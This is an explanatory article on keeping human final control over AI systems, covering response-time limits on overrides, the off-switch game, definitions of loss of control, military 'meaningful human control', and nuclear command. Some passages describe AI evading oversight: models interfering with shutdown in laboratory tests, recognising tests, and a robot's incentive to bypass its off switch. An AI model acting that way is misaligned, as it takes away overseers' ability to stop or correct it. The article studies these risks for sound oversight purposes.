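# Human final control over advanced AI: what it requires in practice, and whether emergency override can work in time

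## What it means for people to have the final say over an AI system

Final human control over an AI system means that people always have the ability and authority to stop, correct or replace it, whatever it is doing. The ability depends on engineering, and the authority depends on laws and organisational rules that set who may intervene and when. The idea goes back at least to a 1951 radio talk in which the mathematician Alan Turing imagined people keeping thinking machines in their place by "turning off the power at strategic moments". *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) starts from that remark and studies the problem mathematically. The problem is now a practical one because AI systems carry out long chains of work on their own, and a fault can spread while the people responsible are asleep or in a meeting.

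An AI model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, which training has adjusted until the model produces useful results. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model if they also have the necessary chips and electricity. Running it to produce outputs or actions is called inference. An AI agent is a model connected to software tools so that it can take a series of actions, such as opening files, sending messages or placing orders, with little or no approval of each step. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines agents similarly and adds that they may delegate tasks to other agents.

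Ending one run of a model does not affect any other copy of its weights, and if an agent has handed part of its task to other agents, that work may continue after it stops. A kill switch, meaning any mechanism for rapid emergency shutdown, can therefore operate at several levels, from the software and its accounts to the network, the chips and the power supply.

### Approving, supervising and having the last word

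A dental practice might let an AI agent manage its appointment book. If the receptionist must approve each change before the agent makes it, the receptionist is in the loop. If the agent moves appointments itself while the receptionist watches a running list of changes and can reverse any of them or pause the agent, the receptionist is on the loop. If the agent works through the weekend while the practice is closed, and the staff discover on Monday what it changed, they were out of the loop.

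Final control is separate from approving individual changes. Suppose the practice rents its agent from a software firm and only the firm can suspend it. The receptionist must approve every change but lacks final control, because each refusal blocks only one proposal and the next arrives a second later. The owner of another practice may approve nothing but be able to withdraw the agent's access from a phone at any hour. That owner has the ability and the authority to override the agent, that is, to stop or reverse what it is doing, but may not find out about a problem soon enough to use them.

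Approving each action is one way to exercise control, but it is demanding. A receptionist who gets 400 requests a day and spends three seconds on each has control in name only. Automation bias, people's tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough, weakens that control further. Real control is usually called meaningful human control, a phrase from the debate over autonomous weapons. It means that the responsible people understand the situation, can change the outcome and have to answer for it. Liu and Xu (2025) note in *Human-controllable AI* that the phrase still has no universally accepted definition, but they treat understanding, working intervention and traceable responsibility as its core.

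Liu and Xu would match the degree of human control to the stakes. Machines could handle routine work such as data entry entirely, humans would supervise recommendations in online shops, and a person would make the decisions for surgical robots and weapons. This is a sensible rule of thumb, but it sorts tasks by how bad a mistake would be and doesn't account for how fast the mistake would unfold. Even an attentive supervisor can't intervene in time when a task of moderate risk goes wrong within seconds.

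### Four conditions

People have the final say in practice only when they know what the system is doing, have a mechanism that stops or corrects it, have the authority to use that mechanism, and face no resistance from the system.

People cannot always learn what an AI system did from its log file. The dental agent's list, for example, may show that an appointment moved but not that the agent also wrote to the patient's insurer. For the most capable models, the difficulty begins before anyone uses them. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), a RAND study, found that detection of dangerous behaviour depends on tests before release and on monitoring by the developers themselves, with few independent checks. Models may also behave differently when tested, and according to Bengio and colleagues, by early 2026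 they regularly recognised test prompts as tests.

Industrial engineers have a strict rule that an emergency shutdown mechanism must be independent of the system it stops. According to an article in PTQ's *Revamps 2025 Issue* (2025), a publication for oil refiners, the system that shuts a plant down in an emergency must share no sensor, computing logic, valve or other final element with the system that runs the plant from day to day. A stop button that sends the agent an instruction to stop breaks this rule because it depends on the agent, which may be what has failed, whereas an order to the bank to refuse the agent's payments satisfies it. Even an independent mechanism needs something to act on. Somani and colleagues warn that containment may fail if an AI system gains control of significant resources before anyone detects the problem. In a memo reported by Axios (2026), Dean Ball, OpenAI's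 head of strategic futures, expects future "sovereign agents" whose weights will not sit in "any single place that a human can pull the plug on". If that forecast came true, a switch in one building would not stop such an agent.

Organisations with working shutdown controls often haven't made clear who has the authority to use them. A night engineer who sees a fault and has the password may still ring a director for permission, because stopping the system will cost money and nobody has said in writing who may do it. Somani and colleagues found the same gap in the safety frameworks that AI companies had published, which contained no clear thresholds for when a loss of control should trigger an emergency response. Software design can also undermine human authority. Liu and Xu give the example of a diagnostic tool whose algorithm can override a physician's correction, so the physician's decision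 has no effect.

Non-resistance takes longer to explain because it depends on how the machine weighs being stopped against finishing its task. That explanation follows a discussion of a constraint that applies even to a machine that never resists.

### The timing test

An override takes time. Someone or something has to detect the problem, a person has to decide what to do, someone has to act, and the action has to take effect. The sum of these intervals is the response time. The time to harm runs from the start of the failure to damage that nobody can undo. Human override works only if

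detection + decision + action + effect < time to harm.

Chemical plants and refineries have long designed their safety systems to satisfy this inequality, and they call its right-hand side the process safety time. The entry on *process safety time* from EEMUA, an association of companies that run industrial equipment, follows the international standard IEC 61508-2. It defines the term as the period between a failure in the process or its control system and the hazardous event that would follow if the safety function did not act. The entry adds that the safety system should respond quickly enough even in the worst case. An alert chain that takes ten minutes at noon and forty minutes on a Sunday night should therefore be treated as taking forty minutes.

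People also can't use the whole interval to respond. PTQ divides process safety time into the period from the failure until a measured quantity reaches the trip point and the period from the trip point until the event. Only the second period is available for a response. Setting the alarm to trip earlier lengthens that period but causes more false alarms.

In a hypothetical case, a company's AI payment agent develops a fault and starts sending 1,000 euros a second to the wrong recipients. The account holds 90,000 euros, so it would be empty after 90 seconds. Because the payments are immediately final, an override after that point would save none of the money.

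| Step (all times invented) | Duration | Clock at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Detection: a monitoring program flags the payments and pages the night engineer | 3 min | 3:00 |
| Decision: the engineer reads the logs and rings the finance manager, who agrees to a stop | 5 min | 8:00 |
| Action: the engineer logs in and withdraws the agent's access | 1 min 30 s | 9:30 |
| Effect: the bank begins to refuse the payments | 30 s | 10:00 |

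Everyone in this chain does their job properly and the switch works, but the engineer's phone rings a minute and a half after the money is gone. Urging people to hurry does not help much. Even if the engineer could act without the phone call and decide instantly, the chain would still take five minutes, more than three times the time available.

Allowing more time before the harm becomes final does help, and so does taking people out of the urgent part. Suppose the company caps the agent's spending at 1,000 euros a minute. Emptying the account now takes 90 minutes, and the same ten-minute chain loses 10,000 euros and saves 80,000. If the bank holds each payment for an hour before it becomes final, the company can recall everything. Or the company can install a circuit breaker, a rule fixed in advance that halts activity automatically when a measured limit is crossed. A limit of 5,000 euros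 in any one minute would stop the faulty agent after about five seconds, and the finance manager could then take all morning to find out what went wrong. People still exercise control here, through the limit they chose weeks earlier. In choosing it, they also accepted that the breaker will trip on the day the agent pays the staff unless someone has planned for that. In *Degrees, Dynamics, and Preparedness*, Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) draw on the study of AI risk to make a similar recommendation, that a system should have only the permissions its task requires.

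When a response depends on a person answering an alarm, safety regulators give it limited credit. *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions*, guidance from Britain's Health and Safety Executive, allows a plant to assume that a basic safety alarm reduces risk by a factor of up to ten, meaning that the alarm and operator together prevent at most nine in ten of the accidents they guard against. If the plant claims a greater reduction, the alarm counts as a safety instrumented system, which has its own standard.

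The time before a failure causes harm is harder to estimate for AI than for industrial systems. An engineer can calculate how long a tank takes to overflow from its volume and the rate of inflow. But nobody can list all the ways a general-purpose agent with access to email, code and money might fail, so the time to harm is a guess, and the worst case may be one that nobody imagined. In *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, Gruetzemacher (2026) acknowledges that some kinds of incident could unfold faster than people can decide how to respond.

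### Why a machine might leave its off switch alone

A machine can resist being switched off even without a survival instinct, because being off would prevent it from achieving its objective. As the computer scientist Stuart Russell put it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". *The Off-Switch Game*, a paper Russell co-wrote, examines the conditions under which a machine would benefit from keeping its off switch working.

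The game has two players, a person and a robot. The robot is considering an action whose value to the person is *U*, which may be positive or negative. The robot is designed to maximize value for the person, but it does not know *U*, only a probability distribution over its possible values. It has three options. It can act at once without consulting the person, which yields *U*. It can switch itself off, which yields 0. Or it can announce the action and wait for the person to either let it proceed or switch it off.

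Assume for now that the person knows *U* and chooses well. The person then permits the action when *U* is positive and presses the switch when it is negative, so that waiting yields whichever is larger, *U* or 0. On average that comes to E[max(*U*, 0)]. Without the person, the best the robot can do is to pick the better of acting and switching off on the strength of its own estimate, which gives max(E[*U*], 0). The first quantity can never be smaller. Whatever *U* turns out to be, max(*U*, 0) is at least *U* and at least 0, and so its average is at least E[*U*] and at least 0:

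E[max(*U*, 0)] ≥ max(E[*U*], 0).

The inequality is strict whenever the robot gives some probability to both good and bad outcomes. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that the inequality is an example of the familiar result that free information never hurts a decision-maker. Here, the person's choice whether to switch the robot off gives the robot information about whether *U* is positive or negative.

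For example, the robot might assign a probability of 0.8 to the action being worth +10 and 0.2 to its being worth −20. Acting at once is then worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4 on average, and switching off is worth 0. Waiting for the person to decide is worth 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8, because the person blocks the action if it is bad. Waiting is therefore worth twice as much as acting at once, even though the robot is fairly confident that the action is good.

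The result depends on the robot being uncertain about the action's value and on the person choosing reliably, as Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge. If the robot is certain that the action is worth +10, waiting and acting now both yield 10, so it gains nothing by asking, and even the slightest chance that the person will press the switch by mistake makes bypassing it the better choice. Human error also matters when the robot is uncertain. If the person in the example makes the wrong choice with probability *q*, regardless of the action's value, waiting is worth 8 − 12*q*, which is better than acting at once only while *q* is below one third. The paper gives the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone, where it would be irresponsible to give the child a big red off switch. If a person presses the switch at random, the robot learns nothing about the action's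 value from their choice and has no reason to keep the switch.

The model also assumes that the person is the only source of information about *U*. A robot with other sources might do better to disable the switch, learn what it needs and then decide for itself. The model further assumes that waiting loses nothing, which is rarely true in practice. If the loss from delay in the example exceeded 4, the robot would do better to act without waiting, so the timing problem would return in another form. Designers also cannot simply make the robot as unsure as possible, because a robot that has no idea what people value is of little use to them, and the loss grows with the number of actions it has to choose among.

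Later papers relaxed some of these assumptions. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) describes the original paper's assumptions about belief and human irrationality as typically unrealistic. It allows any pattern of either and shows that the robot's choice depends on just five statistics. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) studies cases where the players do not see everything. This matters for real oversight because the person at the switch often knows less than the machine about what is happening.

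A larger reservation is that the theorem describes a machine built to maximise human value while genuinely uncertain what humans value, and nobody has shown that current models fit that description. Bengio and colleagues note that developers cannot fully predict or control the behaviour that training produces. In laboratory tests, some models have interfered with attempts to shut them down. The off-switch game is best read as a specification for a cooperative system, and it gives no reason to assume that a given system meets it.

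### What counts as loss of control

The failure of final human control is usually called loss of control, and its two most cited definitions set different thresholds. Somani and colleagues at RAND define it as "situations where human oversight fails to adequately constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI", with unintended and potentially catastrophic consequences. Bengio and colleagues require that one or more general-purpose systems operate outside anyone's control and that regaining control is "either extremely costly or impossible". The glossary of Bengio and colleagues' report uses a slightly different test, "no clear path to regaining control".

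RAND defines loss of control as a failure of oversight, even if people restore it an hour later. The international report's definition depends on whether people can regain control and how hard that is. Suppose an agent copies itself onto servers across several countries and disrupts hospitals until technicians remove it after three days of hard but ordinary work. This would count as loss of control under RAND's definition but probably not under the international report's, because people regained control with manageable effort. The international report uses the narrower definition to separate severe scenarios from everyday misbehaviour. It also sets aside what it calls passive loss of control, in which people rely on AI so heavily for decisions that their own control weakens without any machine evading it.

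Gruetzemacher adopts the narrower definition for planning against catastrophes. The wider one is more useful to the people on duty during an incident. In the first hour nobody knows whether control will be easy, hard or impossible to regain, so they can't use a definition that depends on the answer to decide whether to act. Stix and colleagues compared a range of definitions, found no consensus, and propose treating loss of control as a matter of degree. They place incidents on two scales, how severe the harm is and how hard it is to interrupt, ranging from deviations that are easy to contain to human extinction. A bill by the US senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal uses a still broader definition, under which a system merely behaving contrary to its operators' instructions can count as a loss of control. Under that definition, the dental practice could lose control of its agent during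 routine work.

### The aim as OpenAI's leaders put it

The companies that build the most capable AI systems have begun to state human control as a condition for continuing. On November 30, 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, published a statement called *People must remain in control of the future*. They wrote that the company's core belief is that AI should "maximize human empowerment" and leave people in control of the future. They treated this as a reason both to keep building AI and to limit how capable superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, becomes relative to people. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that they said they "would rather never build superintelligence" if building it meant that people could no longer decide their own future, and that they called on every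 leading laboratory to make the same commitment.

Their argument concerns people's ability to understand an AI more than their ability to switch it off. They warn that even with perfectly aligned AI, "something vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control" (quoted in Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*). An AI could have only goals that people share, leave its off switch alone, and still do things that no one can judge in time. They therefore propose that laboratories agree on limits before building, and that no one pass the next threshold without proof of adequate safeguards. They would set the first threshold by whether people can still monitor what the models do. According to Constantin, the statement does not specify where that first limit should lie, who would check that laboratories respect it, or what would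 happen to a laboratory that did not.

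## Weapons and nuclear command: where "meaningful human control" was defined

Armed forces faced the problem of human control before AI companies did, and much of today's vocabulary comes from a debate about their weapons. Article 36, a British group that campaigns for legal limits on weapons, introduced the phrase "meaningful human control" into that debate in April 2013. Its *Killer Robots* (2013) called on the UK government to commit to such control "over individual attacks". A defence minister had just told parliament that people would always control the operation of weapons systems, which seemed to promise this already. But a 2011 Ministry of Defence doctrine note had described a hypothetical drone that reports possible targets to a supervisor, and called it "only a small technical step" to let the drone fire based on its own sensors. The note added that this would be entirely legal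 with the right safeguards.

The minister and the doctrine note could both be right because nobody had said what counted as control. Someone always decides where a weapon goes and what it looks for, so in the weakest sense people control every weapon. Article 36 added "meaningful" to exclude that weak sense and listed the minimum requirements for the stronger one. The operator and the planners need information about the target area, the purpose of the mission, why the system proposed this particular object as a target, and the weapon's immediate and later effects. A person must start the attack by a positive action. The people who weighed the information and carried out the attack must be accountable for its effects.

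The words "over individual attacks" matter as much as "meaningful". One attack may hit several objects, but control is lost once a weapon goes on to further attacks that each require a new assessment of the target and its surroundings. A commander who approves a week of such attacks in advance cannot know what the targets and surroundings will be for each one.

In November 2013 the group took the argument to diplomats in Geneva. Article 36's *Structuring debate on autonomous weapons systems* (2013) argued that having a person in the loop does not guarantee control if that person just presses a fire button whenever a light comes on. Its main example was the sensor-fused munition, which armies already had. A commander picks an area and launches the weapon, which then searches the area for something that matches a stored description, such as the heat of a combat vehicle's engine, and strikes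 the first match. Tractors and school buses also have warm engines, so they could match too. The commander stays in control if the area is small and the search is short, because the commander can then know who is there and judge the risk to civilians. If the area is larger or the search is longer, that knowledge becomes outdated while the weapon is still searching. The memo warned that better sensors would tempt armies to enlarge the area or lengthen the search.

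### The American formula

The United States chose different wording a few months before the British campaigners published theirs. The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2012) requires designers to build autonomous weapons that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The department kept this wording when it reissued the directive in January 2023.

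Exercising judgment over the use of force does not guarantee control over it. An officer who studies the map, the intelligence and the law before releasing a weapon that will choose its own targets for six hours has exercised judgment, but may control nothing after release. American officials defend "appropriate" as deliberately flexible because no single level of human involvement suits every weapon and setting. A missile defence battery and a patrolling drone, for example, leave people very different amounts of time. But a word that adapts to every setting rules out very little. Human Rights Watch (2023) criticised the new directive for reusing its predecessor's phrase instead of clearing up the ambiguity.

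The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) requires testing to give confidence that a weapon will finish an engagement within the time and area its commander intended, or else break off or ask the operator before continuing. The controls must make clear which actions the operator performs and which the machine performs, and trained operators must have clear procedures for switching functions off. Senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before formal development and again before fielding.

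Several kinds of weapon are exempt from that senior review. One exemption covers systems that defend bases and crewed vehicles against sudden or massed attacks, provided that an operator supervises them and they select "materiel targets", meaning objects and not people. It exists because incoming missiles leave little time for deliberation, but the machine may misjudge whether a target is an object or an aircraft with people in it. The directive also leaves out every system that is not a weapon, a gap that became important in 2026. Its basic terms remain in dispute. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, writes that the Pentagon is pushing AI into weapons while no one can agree on what "autonomous weapons" means, and recommends updating the definitions instead of replacing them.

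### Where the UN talks stand

The diplomats who received the 2013 memo work under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that restricts particular kinds of arms. The phrase caught on there quickly, but UNIDIR, the UN's institute for disarmament research, noticed that speakers were dropping "over individual attacks". One delegation might therefore mean control over a weapon system, another control over its critical functions, and a third control over each attack. Such vagueness helps a phrase spread but gives treaty drafters little to work from. Article 36 (2016) described the phrase as a way to structure the debate rather than its conclusion. By 2025 the CCW's expert group was working with a draft that referred to "context-appropriate human judgement and control", combining the American wording with the campaigners'.

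The talks reached their own deadline in November 2026 without a treaty, or even an agreement to negotiate one. On November 21, after a five-day review conference in Geneva, the member states gave the expert group two more years, 2027 and 2028, to work out an instrument on autonomous weapons. According to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026), they put off deciding whether it will be legally binding. The convention has 128 parties and works by consensus, so even one state can block the rest. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported negotiating a binding instrument or were open to it. The United States preferred voluntary norms, and Russia held that existing humanitarian law already covers these weapons.

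The proposed text became weaker overnight. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026), an account by a treaty supporter, tracks the versions shown on screen in the closed meeting. On Friday afternoon the text proposed negotiating a "framework protocol". At about two on Saturday morning it proposed to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". By half past three, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the prohibitions and restrictions were gone. Swiss officials, whose ambassador presided, called the outcome a significant step forward after more than ten years of talks. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) regretted it. Three days before the vote, in *Autonomous weapons* (2026), the ICRC was still urging states to preserve "meaningful human control over the use of force". Thirteen years after the phrase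 appeared, no treaty defines it, and each government decides for itself what obligations it has.

### Tracking and tracing

*Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), by Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven, is the most influential philosophical attempt to explain what it means to control a machine that nobody is touching, a question diplomats could leave open. It builds on work on free will by John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, who argued that people are responsible for an action when it comes from a process that responds to reasons and is their own. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extended both requirements to systems made up of people, machines and organisations. In their view, such a system is under meaningful human control when it meets two conditions, tracking and tracing.

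Tracking requires the system's behaviour to respond demonstrably to the relevant people's moral reasons in the circumstances. The test is what the system would do if the facts changed. Suppose a drone attacks a warehouse because ammunition is stored there. The drone tracks that reason only if it would have held fire had refugees moved in. Nobody has to be steering the drone at the time, and any amount of software may lie between the people and the explosion. Tracking can fail even when an operator approves every shot, if the operator's screen leaves out a fact that should have stopped the attack.

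Tracing requires at least one person among those who design, deploy or operate the system to be in a position to understand what it can do and what effects its use may have. The same person must also be in a position to understand that others may justly hold them responsible for those effects. A drunk driver, for example, may be incapable of steering at the moment of the crash, but is still responsible because the crash traces to an earlier decision to drink, made while sober. For a weapon, the responsible decision may be made months before the attack, in a design office or a planning meeting.

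The tracing condition fails when knowledge and responsibility belong to different people. For example, an engineer may know how the targeting software errs but never expect to be held responsible for an attack, while the officer who does expect to be held responsible does not know how the software errs.

### The Patriot shootdowns

The Patriot's use in the 2003 invasion of Iraq was a hard test of both conditions. This American air defence system tracks aircraft and missiles by radar, classifies them, and can either recommend firing and wait for the crew's decision or fire automatically unless the crew intervenes. Patriot units shot down two allied aircraft. They hit a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait on the night of March 22–23, killing both crew members, and a US Navy F/A-18 on April 2, killing its pilot.

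The Ministry of Defence published the findings of the British board of inquiry into the Tornado in 2004. The board found that the Patriot's computer had classified the descending aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar, and showed it heading straight for the battery. The crew sent an electronic query asking the aircraft to identify itself as friendly and received no reply. The board thought the Tornado's identification equipment had probably failed, and the battery also lacked the codes for one of the identification modes. Much of the battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could not see the wider air picture. They had about a minute to decide, and they fired after the aircraft had met every criterion in their rules.

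Tracking failed here because the system responded to a flight profile, not directly to the reasons that mattered, which were to destroy missiles attacking the battery and to spare friendly aircraft. The board found the profile too broad because engineers had based it on anti-radiation missiles worldwide instead of the threat in Iraq. It also concluded that if the crew had held fire, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its path changed. But the crew's training had taught them to react quickly and trust the system, and it had focused more on generic threats than on recognising false alarms.

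It is harder to tell whether tracing failed. The crew fired the missile but were poorly placed to understand how the classification could go wrong. The engineers understood the classification but had no control over the crowded airspace above Kuwait. Arguably, some senior officer could have known both that the criteria were loose and that the battery had incomplete information. If so, tracing holds at that officer's level and only tracking failed. The theory sets no threshold for how thoroughly someone must have been able to investigate to count as "in a position to understand", and after an accident it is tempting to find a person who fits.

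The Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, reviewed the Patriot's performance in 2005. It found that the system operated largely automatically and recommended more operator involvement. That would help only if operators could contribute something the system did not. In the Tornado case, a person approved the shot, and a second person looking at the same screen would also have seen a missile. The measures that would have saved the aircraft all had to be taken before the minute in which the crew had to decide: a narrower profile, loaded codes, working communications, and training on false alarms. A weapon that defends a base could well qualify for the exemption in the 2023 directive, since the computer had classified the Tornado as a missile, which is a materiel target.

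### Turning the idea into rules

Commanders can't directly apply a theory of responsibility during operations, so later writers have looked for rules. In *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems* (2021), Daniele Amoroso and Guglielmo Tamburrini start from three roles for the human. A person should catch malfunctions before they harm civilians, be legally accountable, and ensure that a moral agent makes decisions about life and death. How much control these roles require depends on the weapon's mission, where it operates, and how it behaves, for instance whether it loiters for hours in search of targets.

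Amoroso and Tamburrini therefore match levels of control to kinds of use. At the strictest level, people choose the targets themselves. At looser levels, a program proposes targets for a person to approve, or engages them while a supervisor watches and can veto. Strict control is the default, and states can agree on exceptions. The clearest candidate for supervision with a veto is a system that shoots down incoming projectiles, because waiting for approval would defeat its purpose. That reason doesn't apply to a drone that hunts for people in a city. The main practical difference from the American formula, under which the department judges for itself what is appropriate, is that the burden of proof falls on whoever wants less control.

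When a defensive gun fires two seconds after detecting a missile, the supervisor controls it by deciding when to switch it on and which way it may point. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues, in *Meaningful human control: actionable properties for AI system development* (2022), ask designers to settle such matters beforehand. They want designers to state explicitly the situations in which a system may operate, including moral as well as technical limits on its use. People and the machine should have compatible understandings of the task. People's responsibility should match their real ability and authority to act, and designers should be able to link what the system does to people who know they are answerable for it. By that standard, it would be unfair to blame the Patriot crew for information they could not check.

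An article in *Ethics and Information Technology* in 2026 objects that some readings of the requirement are unclear and others undesirable. Tracking requires a system to respond to the relevant reasons of the relevant people, but at the Patriot battery the crew wanted to survive, the pilots wanted to get home, and the planners wanted to protect a whole air campaign. A system can't follow all of these reasons when they conflict, and the definition alone doesn't rank them. Other readings would be harmful to follow. If control required a person to approve every interception, a ship facing a dozen missiles might sink because the approvals took too long. If control meant doing whatever the commander wants, a weapon used to carry out a commander's massacre would meet the requirement.

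The best reply is that human control is only one condition for using a weapon acceptably, and the laws of war still apply to the person who has it. The massacre is a crime by someone who can be put on trial because they were in control. For the ship, differentiated rules of the kind Amoroso and Tamburrini propose place the human decision earlier, when the captain switches the defences on. The drawback of this reply is that once the right amount of control varies with the situation, the phrase "meaningful human control" can't settle a particular case by itself. That takes more specific rules, which states declined to start negotiating in November 2026.

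### When the machine only advises

All these rules concern weapons, but AI that only produces text can also bring militaries close to conflict. In the spring of 2026, during the war with Iran, the US military came close to a confrontation with China over an intelligence report that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme. Lillis and Cohen (2026) disclosed in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, published by CNN on September 18, that the report, which had circulated across the military, was false and that AI had helped produce it. According to *AI-generated false intelligence nearly triggered US operation against Chinese ship* (Geo News, 2026), an analyst had used a chatbot to assess intelligence about the ship's cargo.

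The analyst relied on the chatbot, and the forces that prepared to intercept and board the ship relied on the analyst. Officials found the mistake shortly before the operation was due to begin. By then, "military planes were in the air", and one of CNN's sources believed that the episode "almost started a war" (Keating, 2026, *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks*, citing CNN). CNN did not establish exactly how the analyst had used the AI or how the error came to light. It is therefore unclear whether a routine check caught the report, which would mean the system of control worked, though late, or whether someone happened to ask the right question, which would mean it failed and the error was caught by luck.

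Human control was complete throughout, if measured by approvals. People wrote the report, read it, planned the operation and called it off, and no machine could have launched anything. Jacquelyn Schneider, a former Air Force intelligence officer who now runs a wargaming programme at Stanford's Hoover Institution, told Keating that bad intelligence officers have always failed to ask where their data came from. She said AI makes it much easier to be confident and harder to see the origin. The source of a false claim also becomes harder to see as the claim moves up the ranks. The analyst might have remembered that a chatbot supplied the key sentence, but the planner saw only a finished intelligence report.

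The American directive on autonomous weapons did not apply to this case because a chatbot is not a weapon system. Extended meaningful human control is meant to close that kind of gap by applying the requirement to decision-support systems, which only inform or recommend. It therefore covers the path from raw data to decision as well as the moment when someone authorises force. An early version of the idea appeared in 2013, when Article 36 wanted operators to know why a system had suggested a particular object as a target.

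Applied to advice, tracking requires that a recommendation would have changed if the evidence had been different. A chatbot that would have found nuclear components in almost any cargo list fails this test. Tracing requires that someone who endorsed the report was in a position to know how such a system goes wrong. An organisation that took these conditions seriously would mark which statements in a report came from AI and keep the underlying sources attached. Before any aircraft took off, it would require a second analyst to confirm a claim this serious from those sources, without using the same chatbot. The check would take hours, but a ship at sea usually allows that much time, so this is one of the cases where human review can keep pace if it is compulsory.

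Targeting systems leave less time for human review. The Israeli magazine *+972* reported that in the early months of the Gaza war, soldiers often acted as a "rubber stamp" for Lavender, a system that marked people as suspected militants and was wrong about 10% of the time. Its sources described spending about 20 seconds on each name. The Israeli military disputed this and described its systems as aids to analysts. At 20 seconds a name, an officer who approved every name would approve 180 an hour, about 18 of them wrong at the reported error rate.

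Speed also multiplies familiar kinds of mistakes. On the first day of the Iran war, US forces struck 1,000 targets in a barrage coordinated through Maven, a command system made by Palantir. One was an elementary school in Minab, where more than 150 people died, most of them children. Keating reports that the likely cause was outdated data, and Maven's exact role is still in question. A thousand targets in 24 hours averages one every 86 seconds. Many teams work in parallel, so this figure doesn't show how long anyone spent on the school, but it does show how much checking such a day demands. Palantir afterwards changed the software to review its underlying intelligence again before making a recommendation. This may catch outdated records, but it also gives part of the checking to the system that people are supposed to check.

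### Nuclear command

People who hope that a human could override a false alarm in nuclear command usually cite Stanislav Petrov. On September 26, 1983, Petrov was the duty officer at a Soviet early warning centre when its computers reported an American missile launch and then four more. He judged the alarm false and did not pass it up the chain as an attack, because an American first strike was unlikely to consist of only five missiles and ground radar showed nothing. The alarm was caused by sunlight reflected from clouds, which the satellites had registered as the flare of rocket engines.

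Unlike the Patriot crew, Petrov knew that the warning system was new and doubted it. He also had a second source of evidence that did not depend on the satellites, and a few minutes to think. If any of these had been missing, he would have had little basis for good judgment. His superiors reprimanded him for failing to keep his log during the alarm, which was unlikely to encourage other officers to question a warning.

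The presidents of the two leading AI powers, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping, agreed in Lima on November 16, 2024, that human beings, not AI, should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. The agreement was a political statement that set up no inspections, named no forbidden systems, and did not define "control" or "decision".

The Lima statement also did not cover the information a leader uses to decide. Agahi (2026), in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, describes how the United States is modernising its nuclear command and communications. Its early warning systems already use partly automated methods to detect and track possible launches, and AI could change how they process, verify and present that information. A president who alone can order a launch has the authority that the Lima statement protects, but one who sees only a summary prepared by a model may still be in the position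 of the planners who read about the Chinese ship. In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the United States had gone further than the Lima statement by promising a human in the loop for all actions critical to informing and executing a president's decision.

*AI and Nuclear Command*, published in the Arms Control Association's journal *Arms Control Today* in November 2026, calls for cooperative security agreements that turn the broad political commitment into operational safeguards, so that human launch authority is meaningful once AI is involved. Such safeguards would have to cover procedures, training and decision time, and the earlier cases suggest what each would need.

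A useful procedure would require a different kind of sensor, feeding a separate chain of analysis, to confirm any AI-generated warning before anyone treated it as confirmed. Petrov's radar provided this check only because the system happened to be set up that way. The rule resembles the refiners' principle that a shutdown system must share no parts with the system it shuts down. It would also have to cover summaries, so that an officer briefing a president could say which statements a model had produced and what they were based on. However, two warning systems that look independent may share a model or a data supplier, which can cause both to be wrong at the same time.

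Training would have to include false alarms, some of them plausible and written in fluent prose by a model, and crews would need to practise rejecting them. The Patriot crew had learnt to trust the system and to fire early. But a crew that has seen too many false alarms may dismiss a real one. Commanders would therefore have to measure both kinds of error in exercises and make sure that officers who report honest doubt are not penalised for it.

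Decision time is the hardest of the three to change. A land-based missile takes about half an hour to fly between Russia and the United States, and one fired from a submarine near the coast may take half that or less. Detecting the launch, assessing it and transmitting orders all use up part of that time, which can leave a president with ten minutes or less to decide. AI could shorten the assessment, but the benefit depends on whether a government uses the saved minutes to check the evidence again or plans to launch sooner. The surer way to gain time is to remove the need to decide while missiles are in the air, by keeping forces that can survive a first strike and dropping plans to fire on warning. This requires no software, but a government would have to accept that it might absorb a nuclear strike before responding.

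Rivals would also struggle to verify any of this, because an inspector can count missile silos but can't easily see whether a duty officer waits for the second sensor. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic forces, expired in February 2026 without a successor. Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) nevertheless argues that there is more room for agreement on issues involving both AI and nuclear weapons than on either alone, and the institute has begun a project to find measures that both Beijing and Washington might accept.

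## The European Union's legal duty of human oversight

The European Union made human oversight of civilian AI a legal requirement while diplomats in Geneva were still discussing what it would mean for weapons. *Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2024), usually called the AI Act, excludes military systems. Its heaviest duties apply to systems it classes as high-risk, mainly because of their intended use. The provider, who develops such a system or sells it under their own name, must design it so that people can oversee it, and the deployer, the organisation that uses it, must assign people to do so.

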